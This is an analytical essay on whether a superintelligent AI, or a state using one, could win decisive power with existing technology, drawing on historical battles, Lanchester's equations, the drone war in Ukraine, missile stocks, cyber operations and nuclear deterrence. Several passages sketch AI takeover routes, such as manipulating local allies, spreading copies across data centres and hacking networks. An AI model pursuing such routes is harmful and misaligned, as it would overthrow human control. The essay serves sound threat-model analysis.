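| As it was fought, with both Iraqi mistakes | 2 |
| Iraqi outposts give warning, but the tanks are still behind sand piles | About 2 |
| Iraqi tanks are dug in, but there is still no warning | 5 |
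| Iraqis make neither mistake | Almost 50 |
| Both mistakes, but the Americans have no heat-detecting sights | 16 |
| Both mistakes, and the Americans have neither the sights nor control of the air | 40 |
| Both mistakes, but the Americans arrive strung out | More than 25 |

When the simulated Iraqis corrected both mistakes, they lost about 30 vehicles instead of 86. The simulation covered one battle in open desert, and Biddle warns that simulation is not reality. Still, the results fit the desert exercises, where the side with the weaker tanks usually won because it made few mistakes.

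This is mixed evidence for the existing-technology reply. A superintelligent commander would presumably make very few mistakes and exploit its enemies' mistakes quickly. Against a careless army, it might win battles with very few losses. But in the simulation, defenders only had to dig holes and post sentries to stop an attack by better tanks, and competent armies already do both. Biddle thinks new technology widens the gap between skilled and unskilled armies but does little to change wars between equally skilled ones.

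His comparison stops at good human practice, though. Chess programs beat grandmasters by exploiting moves that looked sound to every human expert. If war is like that, even the best human armies make mistakes that only a superintelligence would notice, and all of them might be as vulnerable as the Iraqis were. But chess players can see the whole board, and their pieces never break down. Nobody knows how far skill in a real war could exceed the best human level.

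### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, has used three sixteenth-century conquests to argue that a small force can sometimes take over a much larger society with only moderately better technology and strategy. He thinks an AI might do the same with no new physical technology, using better software for drones, hacking, intelligence and propaganda.

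Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannon, and set out to conquer an empire of several million people. When he captured its capital, Tenochtitlán, two years later, he had about 1,000 Spanish troops and 80,000 to 200,000 local allies against 80,000 to 300,000 Aztec warriors. Cortés's achievement was to assemble an army on the same scale as the Aztecs' army.

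Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with only 168 soldiers. Most accounts put the emperor's nearby army in the tens of thousands. Pizarro invited the emperor to a meeting, killed the emperor's attendants and took him prisoner. He then gave orders through the emperor and allied with some Inca generals. The Spanish did not gain complete control until 1572.

Afonso de Albuquerque, a Portuguese commander, set out in 1506 to seize the ports that controlled trade in the Indian Ocean. He usually had about a thousand soldiers, and he faced richer states that sometimes had more cannon than he did. In 1511 he took Malacca, which reportedly had about 20,000 defenders. His attack on Aden failed in 1513 and left the Red Sea route open, so Kokotajlo overstates his success in saying that Albuquerque had carried out the whole plan by that year.

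The most common rival explanation is disease. Macmillan's *Spaniards Conquer Indian Empires*, a chapter from a history textbook, holds that smallpox contributed as much to the fall of Tenochtitlán as military resources and strategy did. Critics of Kokotajlo add that in Peru an epidemic had already killed the emperor and his heir, setting off the civil war that Pizarro exploited. Kokotajlo replies that smallpox reached the Aztecs only after Cortés had seized their emperor and fought his way out of the capital, and that it killed Cortés's allies too. He also points out that Afonso had no help from disease. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo said that reading history books on the subject had not changed his overall opinion.

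The technology gap may also have been larger than Kokotajlo allows. Europe and Asia had long had steel and horses, but the Americas had neither. Afonso's enemies had guns, but the Portuguese had better warships, which mattered a great deal in a campaign for ports. In reply, Kokotajlo imagines Cortés giving all his equipment to 500 local warriors, training them and going home, and doubts that they would have conquered Mexico.

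In his view, they would have lacked experience. The Spanish had already conquered the Canary Islands, the Portuguese had been seizing African ports for about a century, and Pizarro could learn from Cortés. Their opponents had never dealt with such people and misjudged what they would do. This account is plausible, but it creates a problem for the comparison, because no AI will have practised taking over the world. Kokotajlo suggests that higher intelligence might serve as well as experience. That assumption is disputed, as is the similar one behind the nanotechnology scenarios, that thought can replace laboratory tests.

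He also says that the conquistadors had few failures. But some expeditions failed badly. Pánfilo de Narváez, whom Cortés had defeated in Mexico, led about 300 men into Florida in 1528, and only four of them reached Mexico alive.

Local allies are probably the most useful part of these stories for thinking about AI. Cortés found an existing conflict between the Tlaxcalans and the Aztecs and put himself at the centre of it. An AI that advised one side in a human conflict might gain power in much the same way, with soldiers and weapons that other people supplied. Cortés still needed two years, and the method depends on finding deep divisions and on allies who don't realise what they are helping to build.

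### Friction and judgment

In *On War* (1832), the Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz used *friction* to mean everything that makes simple plans hard to carry out in war. Rain, exhaustion, fear, lost messages and broken wheels are each minor, but they add up. If an operation has 20 independent steps and each has a 95 percent chance of finishing on schedule, the chance that they all do is only 36 percent. At 99 percent per step, it rises to 82 percent.

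An AI could reduce some of this friction. It would not get tired, and it could notice a late convoy and reroute the others within seconds. It could also allow for breakdowns and bad weather by setting aside spare vehicles and time, because these problems follow rough averages. An enemy's actions are harder to allow for because the enemy chooses them to do the most damage.

The economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay developed this idea into the best-known argument against fully automated war. *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020) divides a decision into data, prediction, judgment and action. Prediction means filling in missing information, and judgment means deciding what matters, such as how many civilian deaths a commander should risk to capture a bridge. Goldfarb and Lindsay argue that as AI makes prediction easier, good data and clear judgment become more valuable,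 just as cheaper bread raises the demand for butter.

Goldfarb and Lindsay expect automation to work best where data are plentiful and goals are clear, as in logistics and administration. Where goals are clear but data are poor, automated weapons may attack the wrong people. Where data are plentiful but goals are difficult, as in much intelligence work and planning, they expect people and machines to work together. They think people will keep the advantage in strategy and command, where goals are difficult and data are poor. In a longer treatment, *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), they conclude that relying more on AI will make people more important in war.

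The part of their argument about judgment mostly does not apply to a superintelligence. They were writing about machine-learning systems that make predictions for human commanders, and they explicitly set aside AI that matches or surpasses the human mind. A superintelligence acting for itself would already have goals and would not need an officer to supply them. A government directing an AI would still have to decide what it wanted, but a capable AI could apply those wishes to new situations without asking an officer each time.

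Goldfarb and Lindsay's points about data and enemies hold up better. They expect that if AI becomes good at solving a particular problem, a clever opponent will change the problem. The opponent might feed the AI false data, hide among civilians or try to break up the AI's alliances. They think this could make wars longer and less decisive. A superintelligence would adapt too, probably faster, but its opponents would still be trying to make its experience useless.

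### Forecasting people who try not to be predictable

An ambusher who can watch only one of two roads has to predict which one a convoy will take. If the convoy's commander has habits, a good enough AI may learn them and predict the road correctly every time. But if the commander tosses a coin, any AI will be right half the time, however intelligent it is. If the commander picks at random from ten equally good roads, it will be right one time in ten. *AI prediction services and risks of war* makes the same point about attacks on a momentary weakness, where an adversary may quickly cancel the attacker's advantage by acting at random.

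But choosing a road by coin toss wastes fuel and trucks if one road is much worse than the other, since the commander would use it half the time. If both roads lead into a trap, the AI doesn't have to guess which one the commander will pick. It also wouldn't have to guess if it had enough drones to watch both roads, but that advantage would come from having more drones.

Recent tests suggest that AI now predicts ordinary events about as well as expert human forecasters. The forecasting platform Metaculus runs contests in which AI systems and professional forecasters answer the same questions, and the AI systems can't see the professionals' answers. In the second quarter of 2025, a team of ten professionals beat a team of the best bots by about 20 points per question. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that their lead had shrunk to 0.26 points by summer 2026, statistically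 indistinguishable from a tie. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported a similar result on a separate test against people with outstanding forecasting records.

The improvement was very quick, which weakens any claim that AI is inherently bad at judging politics and world events. But using more bots doesn't by itself produce good judgment. Wilson found that the ten best bots nearly matched the professionals, while a team combining all 274 lost by about 12 points per question.

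The scores don't yet show whether AI will go far beyond the best people. AI may simply have been passing the human level at the time of the latest contest. The professionals may also be close to the limit of what anyone can predict from public information, in which case AI scores will soon level off. Contests in 2027 and 2028 should help distinguish these possibilities.

Even a large lead in forecasting would leave the military question mostly untested. In spring 2026, Metaculus asked forecasters how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing by mid-March, among other questions. Some concerned geopolitics, but the forecasters were only observers. No opponent changed its behavior to make their forecasts wrong or planted false news to mislead them. They did not have to plan a campaign in which each move changed the other side's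 next move, or estimate how an enemy would respond to an unprecedented event.

There is little evidence from actual wars. *In the Iran war, it looks like AI helped with operations*, by Gary Marcus, suggests that AI helped the United States with operations in its 2026 war with Iran but not much with strategy, since the Americans failed to anticipate Iran's countermoves. Marcus, a long-standing critic of current AI, was paraphrasing other people's criticisms of the war from memory, and he only presumes that planners used AI for strategy. Even if he is right, commanders may have ignored good advice from the AI.

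An AI might gain more from spying than from forecasting. *AI prediction services and risks of war* argues that predicting an adversary's military actions in depth would probably require aggressively collecting data from that adversary. An AI that had broken into the enemy's networks could read its orders, even if a commander had tossed a coin to make them unpredictable, as long as the result was sent by radio. The enemy could respond by sending orders by hand or letting local officers decide, which would protect its plans but slow its coordination.

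## Whether large numbers of known weapons decide wars

If an AI cannot predict which of two roads a convoy will take, it can send drones to watch both. With enough machines, it might make up for poor foresight in the same way across a whole war. This approach works only if a side with far more ordinary weapons can win even against careful opponents who adapt.

### Lanchester's laws

In 1916 the British engineer Frederick Lanchester published equations for how two armies wear each other down, and military analysts still use versions of them. *A Generalization of Lanchester's Model of Warfare* (2021) gives the two basic cases, aimed and unaimed fire. In aimed fire, each unit picks out an enemy, hits it and moves on to the next. Unaimed fire includes shelling a wood where the enemy is hiding.

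Call the armies Red and Green, with R and G units left at any moment. If each Green unit destroys g Red units a day by aimed fire, and each Red unit destroys r Green units, then

dR/dt = −gG

dG/dt = −rR

Multiplying the first equation by rR and the second by gG makes the right-hand sides equal, so rR² and gG² fall at the same rate and rR² − gG² stays constant throughout the battle. This is the square law, under which an army's strength is the effectiveness of each unit multiplied by the square of the number of units.

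Suppose 3,000 Red drones meet 1,000 Green drones of equal quality. The difference between the squares of their numbers is 9 million minus 1 million, or 8 million. When Green has lost all its drones, Red still has √8,000,000, or about 2,830, which is 94 percent of its force. To fight to a draw, Green would need drones nine times as effective. Red benefits twice from its numbers, because it has three times as many drones shooting and Green's fire is spread over three times as many targets.

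With unaimed fire, the number of hits also depends on how many targets there are in the area:

dR/dt = −gRG

dG/dt = −rRG

Now rR − gG stays constant, which is the linear law. Red would finish with 2,000 drones, or 67 percent of its original force, and Green could draw with weapons only three times as good. *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025) associates the linear law with hand-to-hand fighting and indirect fire, and the square law with direct fire.

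| Numbers, at equal quality | Larger side's survivors, linear law | Larger side's survivors, square law | How much better the smaller side's units must be for a draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 1 | 50 percent | 87 percent | 2 times (linear), 4 times (square) |
| 3 to 1 | 67 percent | 94 percent | 3 times (linear), 9 times (square) |
| 8 to 1 | 88 percent | 99 percent | 8 times (linear), 64 times (square) |

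If two rivals started with equal industries and one doubled its industry three times while the other's didn't grow, it could build eight times as many weapons. If fighting strength rose with the square of numbers, as in Lanchester's square law, the other side would need weapons 64 times as good to hold out.

But the square law assumes that every unit can see and hit the enemy from the start. *The Least Action-Augmented Lanchester Model* (2025) notes that the law also assumes neither side can receive reinforcements, and suggests that such rigid equations may miss much of how real armies lose strength. In real battles, soldiers hide, run out of ammunition or retreat long before all of them are killed or wounded.

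Attackers also seldom arrive all at once. Suppose 3,000 drones attack 2,000 equally good ones. If the attackers arrive together, they win with about 2,240 left. If they arrive in three waves of 1,000, the defenders have about 1,730 left after the first wave, 1,410 after the second and 1,000 after the third, so the smaller side wins with half its force left.

According to the Dupuy Institute's *Are There Only Three Ways of Assessing Military Power?* (2016), which summarises Biddle's work, nobody has found empirical support for Lanchester's theory or for the popular rule that an attacker needs three times the defender's numbers. Lanchester's laws are still useful for showing that a numerical advantage matters most when a commander can use the whole force against visible targets, and much less when the enemy can hide or fight one part of that force at a time.

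### Superior resources in past wars

Historical studies find a much weaker link between numbers and victory than the square law suggests. In *Military Power*, Biddle (2006) concluded that standard measures of national strength predict military results no better than a coin flip.

Biddle tested his theory with three case studies, statistics from three databases and the simulation of 73 Easting. In two of the case studies, the usual theories made clear predictions that turned out to be wrong. In March 1918, a German offensive broke through the British lines, although trenches and machine guns seemed to give the defenders every advantage. In July 1944, the Germans stopped a British attack near Caen within a few miles, although the British had more than a thousand tanks and attacked after a huge air bombardment. Biddle attributed both outcomes to how well each side used cover, dispersal and reserves.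 He wrote that superior numbers can be decisive or almost irrelevant, depending on how both sides use their forces.

Experts who counted weapons before the Gulf War also made poor forecasts. Even the closest estimate of American casualties was more than twice the real number. The next best was six times too high, and some official projections were more than 200 times too high.

Ludvík (2015), in *The Poverty of Statistics*, looked at nine wars between great powers over 160 years. The side that had spent more on its military before the war won six of them, and the side with the larger peacetime army won four. Nine coin tosses would give at least six heads about a quarter of the time, so the result for spending could easily be chance.

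Lindley and Schildkraut used a larger sample but measured how often the country that started a war won it. Between 1815 and 1991, initiators won 55 percent of 79 large wars, but only 43 percent of the 47 after 1900 and 33 percent of the 23 after 1945. Governments presumably start wars because they expect to win, so many must have misjudged their advantage. Lindley and Schildkraut also found that relative power often predicted the outcome poorly.

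These studies probably understate the value of a very large advantage, because hopelessly outmatched countries usually give in without fighting. Most wars that do happen are ones both sides thought they might win. Studying only professional basketball players would similarly understate how much height matters, since short people rarely become professionals. Biddle recognised that this selection could distort any study based on wars that took place, which is one reason he also used simulations.

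How well resources predict victory also depends on how they are measured. In *The Power of Nations* (2018), the political scientist Michael Beckley argued that analysts should count a country's net resources, meaning what it has left after feeding, policing and looking after its own people. As a rough measure, he multiplied GDP by GDP per person. Suppose one country produces $10 trillion with a billion people, and another produces $8 trillion with 100 million. The second scores more than six times as high despite its smaller economy. Beckley found that this measure predicted the winners of past wars and disputes better than GDP alone. It also fits the record of several hundred battles fought from 1898 to 1987, in which armies from more developed economies regularly got better results per soldier than armies from less developed ones.

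This supports the existing-technology reply. A robot economy would have very high net resources because machines do not need food, housing or pensions, and its owner could put most of its output into weapons or more factories. But Beckley's data include no such economy, and the measure may not work so far outside the range he tested.

Even a large economic advantage takes time to matter. In both world wars, the side with more soldiers and equipment won. But *Why the Wealthy Won* (2014) argues that economic strength began to matter only after Germany's early offensives had failed, at the Marne in 1914 and outside Moscow in 1941. France had rich allies in 1940, but they could not save it in the six weeks before it fell. The side leading an industrial explosion would therefore want a long war, or no war until its factories were far ahead, while its rivals would want to fight early.

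A superintelligence might avoid one common reason strong countries lose wars. Biddle notes that a weak but determined state can beat a strong one that lacks resolve. North Vietnam could never have invaded the United States, but the United States left Vietnam because the war had taken more lives and money than Americans were willing to give. An army of robots would lose machines instead of people, so its owner could keep fighting for longer, especially if the owner was an AI that cared little about the losses.

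### Drones in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine is the best test so far of what mass-produced drones can do. Both sides fly thousands of them along a front of about 1,200 kilometres, and many cost several hundred dollars. The Star's *Drones dominate Ukraine battlefield four years into fighting* (2026) cites a French estimate that drones caused less than 10 percent of casualties in 2022 and up to 80 percent in 2025. Ukraine expects to build 7 million drones in 2026, after roughly doubling output every year since 2023, according to Euromaidan Press's *Russo-Ukrainian war, day 1434*.

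Even this many drones have not broken the front in Ukraine. The analysis site Re: Russia puts Russia's gains in 2025 at 4,000 to 5,000 square kilometres, less than 1 percent of Ukraine. More than 400,000 Russian soldiers were killed or wounded, roughly 100 per square kilometre. The advance slowed further in 2026. Euromaidan Press' *Russia's advance in Ukraine slows as casualties per square kilometer rise 3.5-fold* reports that Russia took 450 to 550 square kilometres a month at its fastest in 2025, and that the rate fell steadily from December.

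Re: Russia attributes the stalemate to the difficulty of gathering a large force. Drones watch a strip up to 20 kilometres wide and soon find and attack any large group of soldiers or vehicles that enters it. By May 2026 the strip was up to 30 kilometres wide in places, according to DW's *Ukraine's kill zone, where drones hunt humans* (2026). Armies have responded by giving up vehicles and spreading out. The French Institute of International Relations (Ifri) quotes Russian sources who say that ten men can sometimes hold off a reinforced company, which usually has well over a hundred soldiers.

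This resembles the attack in separate waves. Russia may have more soldiers than Ukraine, but it cannot bring many of them to one place at once, so it loses most of the advantage the square law would give it.

Ukraine's General Staff counted a record 68,104 Russians killed or wounded in November 2026, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russia's Troop Losses Hit Record 68,104 in November*. Militarnyi's *20,000 in November and More Than 50,000 in Autumn 2026* (2026) reports that Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces hit more than 20,000 Russian soldiers that month, a little under a third of the total. This is consistent with the estimate of 80 percent, because other Ukrainian units also fly drones. Both counts come from one side in the war, and outsiders cannot easily check them.

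Russian commanders also add to their losses from drones by ordering attacks that are likely to fail. *Why Russian losses in Ukraine are surging — again* (Rushton, 2026) reports a statement by Ukraine's 1st Azov Corps that Russian officers receive deadlines for capturing places and then cannot call off an unsuccessful assault. A more careful enemy would probably lose fewer soldiers.

Even so, the defenders' drones are less effective in fog. When Russia attacked under fog on 13 November 2026, the drone forces hit 437 soldiers, down from 688 the day before, according to *Ukraine's drone forces beat their daily record for Russian troops hit* (Vivdych, 2026). Russia has also sent small groups on foot to slip between Ukrainian positions. Ukrainian drone operators say that only one in fifteen of these soldiers survives, but the conflict monitor ACLED thinks the tactic, together with attacks on the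 operators, has made drone defence less efficient. Ukraine is short of soldiers, so even a few survivors can be hard to remove.

Similarly, Russia's mass use of long-range drones in 2025 did great damage but did not make Ukraine surrender. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, counted about 56,700 Russian air attacks on civilian targets that year, up from 13,300 in 2024, and 96 percent of them used long-range drones. Ukraine shot down 98 percent of these drones in February but as few as 80 percent in October, so the share getting through rose as much as tenfold. Mass production can also be attacked. Ukraine struck Russian drone factories and their suppliers, and the number of long-range drones that Russia launched fell steadily from August.

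It is uncertain how far this applies to a superintelligence, because neither side in Ukraine has an overwhelming advantage in drones. Kyiv Independent's *How Ukraine gained the upper hand in the drone war against Russia* describes a significant shift in Ukraine's favour, but Russia still has a very large drone force. China helps sustain Russia, and Western countries help sustain Ukraine. Euromaidan Press argues that this support is why both sides can survive so much attrition. A leader whose rivals had no drones, or had lost their suppliers, would face a much easier war.

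A rough calculation from the war in Ukraine suggests that 100 million drones could cause about 9 million casualties, several times the active strength of any army in the world. It assumes that Ukraine built about 3.5 million drones in 2025, half its target for 2026, and that drones caused 80 percent of 400,000 Russian casualties, which works out to about eleven drones built for each casualty. Denain and Rivière think factories could be making at least 100 million drones a year by the end of 2030, though most would not be weapons. Each casualty would surely take more drones as soldiers learned to hide, but a force of that size could still cause heavy casualties even if it wasted a great many drones.

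Flying drones can't hold a town, however, because someone or something has to search the cellars and stay there. Ukraine has begun to use ground robots for some of the work near the front. They completed more than 30,000 missions in October 2026, up from 7,511 in January (Farrell, 2026, *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month*). Those missions include carrying supplies and evacuating the wounded, which are easier than capturing a building. If robots could take and hold ground, an attacker could accept losses that no human army could survive. It might tolerate losing fourteen machines out of fifteen if it could replace them within a month.

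However, drones have so far helped the side with the smaller economy. Seven million drones at a few hundred dollars each cost a few billion, which a middle-sized country can afford. If cheap drones make attacking harder than defending, a country with ten times as many as its neighbour might still be unable to conquer it if the neighbour is well prepared.

### Missile stocks in the war with Iran

In the 2026 war between the United States and Iran, both sides fired expensive missiles much faster than factories could replace them.

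American Patriot and THAAD missiles shoot down incoming ballistic missiles. In July, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank, estimated that the United States had used about 65 percent of its Patriot interceptors, leaving fewer than 1,000 (Army Times, 2026). The stock of THAAD interceptors had fallen by about 38 percent, to between 234 and 278. These declines took less than six months (Korte, 2026). The exact figures are uncertain. Another institute estimated that the United States had used nearly 40 percent of its THAAD interceptors in the first 16 days (Small Wars Journal, *Magazine depth*, 2026).

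Park's *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories* describes the interception rates against Iranian attacks as high but not perfect. The attacks caused casualties and badly damaged bases, but they did not reduce American operations. Park is concerned about the next war because the United States now has fewer interceptors for a possible conflict with China.

Missile defence can fail suddenly when interceptors run out. Suppose a country has 1,000 interceptors, each with an 80 percent chance of hitting its target, and fires two at every incoming missile. If the shots are independent, each missile has a 4 percent chance of getting through, so about 20 out of 500 will hit. The defender then has no interceptors left. If the attacker fires 200 more missiles, all of them will get through, bringing the total to about 220, so a 40 percent larger attack causes eleven times as many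 hits.

Because of this threshold, production can decide a missile war even if neither side has better weapons. American production is slow. Ynetnews reports that the United States fired more than 1,000 Tomahawk cruise missiles in the war and received 207 new ones in 2026. At that pace, replacing the missiles it fired would take nearly five years. The navy used fewer Standard Missiles, which warships fire, but rebuilding those stocks should still take about two years. The shortage began before this war. CSIS's *The Depleting Missile Defense Interceptor Inventory* says the United States reportedly used more than 150 THAAD interceptors during Israel's twelve-day war with Iran in June 2025.

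An actor that could double missile production every year would therefore have a real advantage over today's armed forces, even with current designs. It would still have to turn a general industrial lead into missiles, and a factory for robot arms cannot simply start making them because they contain specialised parts. But the war with Iran suggests that large modern armed forces keep only enough of some important weapons for a few months of fighting.

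### Attacks that need no factories

Cyber operations need little manufacturing. An AI that found a flaw in widely used software could exploit it with computers it already had, and many copies of the AI could attack different networks at once. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that two OpenAI models had, without human help, taken over its hardest simulated company network, which had no active defenders.

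Control over a network can matter as much as having a great many weapons. In January 2026 Russia began fitting large numbers of drones with terminals for Starlink, the satellite internet service run by the American company SpaceX. The terminals extended the drones' range and let them attack Ukrainian supply routes. SpaceX blocked Russian users in Ukraine on 1 February, and the Institute for the Study of War found that this soon made it harder for Russia to attack those routes. A cyberattack with the same effect would make a large fleet less useful without destroying any of it.

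Large numbers of identical machines may be especially vulnerable to cyberattack, since one software flaw could affect all of them. An AI that relied on a billion drones would need to protect them against every capable rival, including rivals with their own AI systems.

Cyberattacks rarely win wars by themselves. Russia disabled thousands of satellite modems just as it invaded Ukraine in 2022, but Ukraine kept fighting. Victims can repair software, switch to other systems or disconnect machines. An attacker would gain most if its soldiers or robots could move before the repairs were finished.

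Some of the doubt about untested designs also applies to cyberattacks. If an AI has a copy of the software it plans to attack, it can practise repeatedly in private. But it usually won't have an exact copy of an enemy's military network, including its odd settings and forgotten machines. Trying the attack on the real network would be a better test, but it might alert the enemy.

### Nuclear retaliation

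Nuclear weapons are the hardest problem for the argument that existing technology is enough to gain decisive power. A rival has a second-strike force if its nuclear weapons can survive a first attack and be used to retaliate. With enough surviving warheads to destroy things the leader wants to keep, it doesn't have to match the leader's drones or factories.

Suppose a country keeps its nuclear missiles on 200 separate launchers, and an attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each one. On average, two launchers will survive, and if the chances are independent, the attacker has only a 13 percent chance of destroying them all. Even at 99.9 percent per launcher, there is still an 18 percent chance that at least one survives. Destroying 99 percent of an ordinary army's weapons can be enough for an attack to succeed, but the few nuclear missiles that survive could still destroy several of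 the attacker's cities.

Nuclear threats do not deter everything. Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982 even though Britain had nuclear weapons, and Ukraine sent troops into Russia's Kursk region in 2024. A much stronger power might exploit this by advancing in small steps, none of which seemed worth a nuclear war. But taking over the whole world would eventually threaten the survival of every other government, and that is when a threat to retaliate is most believable.

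Deterrence also requires an opponent with something to lose. A government has cities and citizens, but an AI acting for itself might care about neither. It would still need computers and electricity, and today's big data centres are easy targets. If the AI had spread copies of itself across many countries, its enemies might have to bomb their own data centres to hurt it. A rival might also not know whom to threaten. Nuclear deterrence is therefore most clearly an obstacle for a state that directs an AI.

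People were debating whether technology could remove the threat of retaliation before the current worry about AI. In *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued that more accurate missiles and better sensors were already making nuclear forces easier to destroy. In the scenario published in 2025 with AI 2027's forecasts, American defence officials wonder whether AI could undermine nuclear deterrence and whether a six-month lead might leave an opponent blind and defenceless.

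In *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?*, an August 2025 essay in Foreign Affairs, the security scholars Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani accept that AI could help a country find enemy launchers, interfere with their communications and improve missile defences. But they doubt that it would make any government confident enough to risk a first strike, because the attack would have to work almost perfectly and the other side could take countermeasures. Fear that AI might make such a strike possible could still encourage countries to build more weapons or launch them sooner.

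Existing technology might help most with finding missile launchers. Satellites and drones already photograph roads where missile trucks travel, and AI can search the pictures far faster than people can. Governments can respond by using decoys, hiding launchers in tunnels and moving them often. Submarines are harder to find because light and radio waves do not travel far through seawater.

Very large numbers of drones might help even with finding submarines. The oceans cover about 360 million square kilometres. An underwater drone that could detect a submarine 5 kilometres away would cover about 79 square kilometres, so watching every ocean at once would take at least 4.6 million drones. That is fewer than the flying drones Ukraine expects to build in 2026, although each would cost far more. This would be rearranged technology if existing sensors were good enough, but nobody knows whether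 a cheap drone could reliably hear a quiet submarine at that distance. If the drones needed much better sensors, the plan would depend on a new design. The drones would also need power for months and a way to report what they heard.

Attacking communications would need less hardware, but it might not stop retaliation. British submarines carry sealed letters in which the prime minister tells the captain what to do if the government has been destroyed. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to pass on a launch order if its leaders were dead, and Russia is widely believed to have kept it. The testing problem would be most severe for a cyberattack on such systems, because the attacker could find out whether it had worked only by starting the war.

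The remaining approach is to shoot down the missiles that survive. In the war with Iran, interception rates were high enough to keep American bases working, but a 95 percent rate against 300 nuclear warheads would let 15 through. The United States has only a few dozen interceptors built to stop intercontinental missiles, which fly much faster than most of the missiles Patriot was designed to stop. An industrial explosion could supply many thousands more. But a reliable defence would probably also need better ways to tell warheads from decoys, and perhaps interceptors in orbit, and nobody has built a working system of that kind. Building one would take years, and rivals would see it and could add warheads and decoys or attack before it was ready.

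## Whether a leader could keep its lead while others watch

Rivals who could see a country building a missile defence could also see its new mines, steel mills and power stations, and they might respond by building their own. The first country to begin an industrial explosion would have to keep its lead through years of construction that its rivals could see.

### What a head start is worth

Suppose two countries have equal industries, and each doubles its output every year once robots can run its factories. If one starts two years before the other, it will have four times the output by the time the other starts. Binder uses this example to show how far behind a short delay could leave a country. But if the follower then grows at the same rate, the leader will continue to have four times as much output.

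The ratio is 2 raised to the power of the head start divided by the doubling time.

| Head start | Doubling every 2 years | Doubling every year | Doubling every 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.2 times | 1.4 times | 2 times |
| 1 year | 1.4 times | 2 times | 4 times |
| 2 years | 2 times | 4 times | 16 times |
| 4 years | 4 times | 16 times | 256 times |

Leads in AI have been short. Wildeford and Delaney estimate in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that China was about six months behind the United States in the years up to 2025. If industry doubles every year, a six-month head start lets the leader grow by a factor of 1.4 before the follower starts, so a follower that began with twice the leader's industry would still be ahead. Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether authoritarian states might come to dominate industry even after losing the race to build advanced AI.

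A head start also gives a smaller advantage in the early years, when growth is slow. On Binder's schedule, electricity supply takes about four years to double the first time and two years the second. A country two years ahead would have roughly 1.4 times its rival's supply at the end of its own fourth year, twice as much at the end of its sixth, and four times as much only after both countries had reached yearly doubling. The rival would have several years to notice the gap while it was still small.

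### Growth that speeds up with size

Tom Davidson looks for a way the ratio could keep rising in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). If it could, a country might gain a decisive strategic advantage without attacking anyone or breaking any international norm. His argument is that AI lets an economy turn its output into more workers, who produce more output, and that together with other feedbacks this makes growth faster as the economy gets larger. He illustrates it with the formula

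Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is an economy's starting output, t is time and k sets the pace. The growth rate at any moment is kY, so an economy that is twice as large grows twice as fast.

Suppose one economy starts at 2 and another at 1, and k is 0.05 per year. The larger economy initially grows at 10 percent a year and the smaller at 5 percent.

| Year | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Ratio |
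|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 1.33 | 3 |
| 8 | 10 | 1.67 | 6 |
| 9 | 20 | 1.82 | 11 |

The smaller economy reaches 2, the larger economy's starting size, in year 10, so it is always exactly ten years behind. But growth speeds up, so the same ten-year delay means a larger and larger gap in output. The formula gives the larger economy infinite output in year 10, so growth would have to slow down before then.

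A leader would not increase its relative lead just by copying known factories. The von Neumann growth rate does not depend on an economy's size, so two countries that keep building the same machines in the same way will stay the same size relative to each other. Growth can keep accelerating only if production methods improve, through research or experience. Experience might be enough for a while, since manufacturers usually learn to make a familiar product more cheaply. But Davidson thinks mature technology could let an economy double in weeks, far faster than anyone has calculated for present industry. It is therefore easier to explain how a leader gets ahead with existing technology than how its relative lead grows.

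A similar problem affects an estimate that Davidson and MacAskill discuss, that having twice a rival's GDP could mean being 30 years ahead in technology. Rich countries have taken about 30 years to double their output, so in the past an economy twice as large was often about 30 years more advanced. A country that doubled its output by building more of the same factories would have twice as many drones as its rival, but the drones would be no more advanced.

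### Trade, missing suppliers and copying

Trade makes it harder for one country to pull ahead of the others. Countries that trade freely grow more like a single large economy, and if large economies grow faster, the largest trading bloc should grow fastest. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it stopped trading and everyone else had the same AI, the rest of the world would outgrow it.

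Davidson concludes that a country or bloc would need more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. The United States and its allies together already have that much. He thinks the United States could reach it alone, because Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution and a similar rise would give the United States about 70 percent. America's 25 percent share cannot grow eightfold, so the comparison makes sense only for the ratio of American output to everyone else's, which would go from 1:3 to 8:3. Britain is also only a rough precedent because it started from a much smaller share.

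Even a bloc with more than half of world output would lack some suppliers. No country can make advanced chips by itself, and without trade the United States would have to rediscover what the Dutch company ASML knows about chipmaking machines. Davidson supposes that a sudden end to trade might cut every country's output to a third of its current level, which would leave their shares of world output unchanged.

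This assumption favors the leader, because countries that kept trading with each other would probably lose less. If a leader with 60 percent of world output lost two-thirds of its output while the others lost one-third of theirs, its share would fall to about 43 percent. Davidson suggests that the leader could avoid this by separating gradually, or by using the threat of separation to get better terms. He also thinks the loss would be brief if the economy were doubling every week. At one doubling a year, recovering from a two-thirds loss would take about 19 months.

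Davidson worries most about the objection that a leader's technology would spread to rivals through trade, copying or theft, a process called diffusion. Japan and China grew faster than the United States for decades by adopting what others had invented. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model partly by copying American training techniques. When OpenAI announced its o1 model, it published a graph showing that performance rose with the computing power used to answer a question, and Davidson thinks that graph alone made similar systems much easier to build. Rivals can also pay to use a model and train their own on its answers, and they can take a robot apart to learn how it works.

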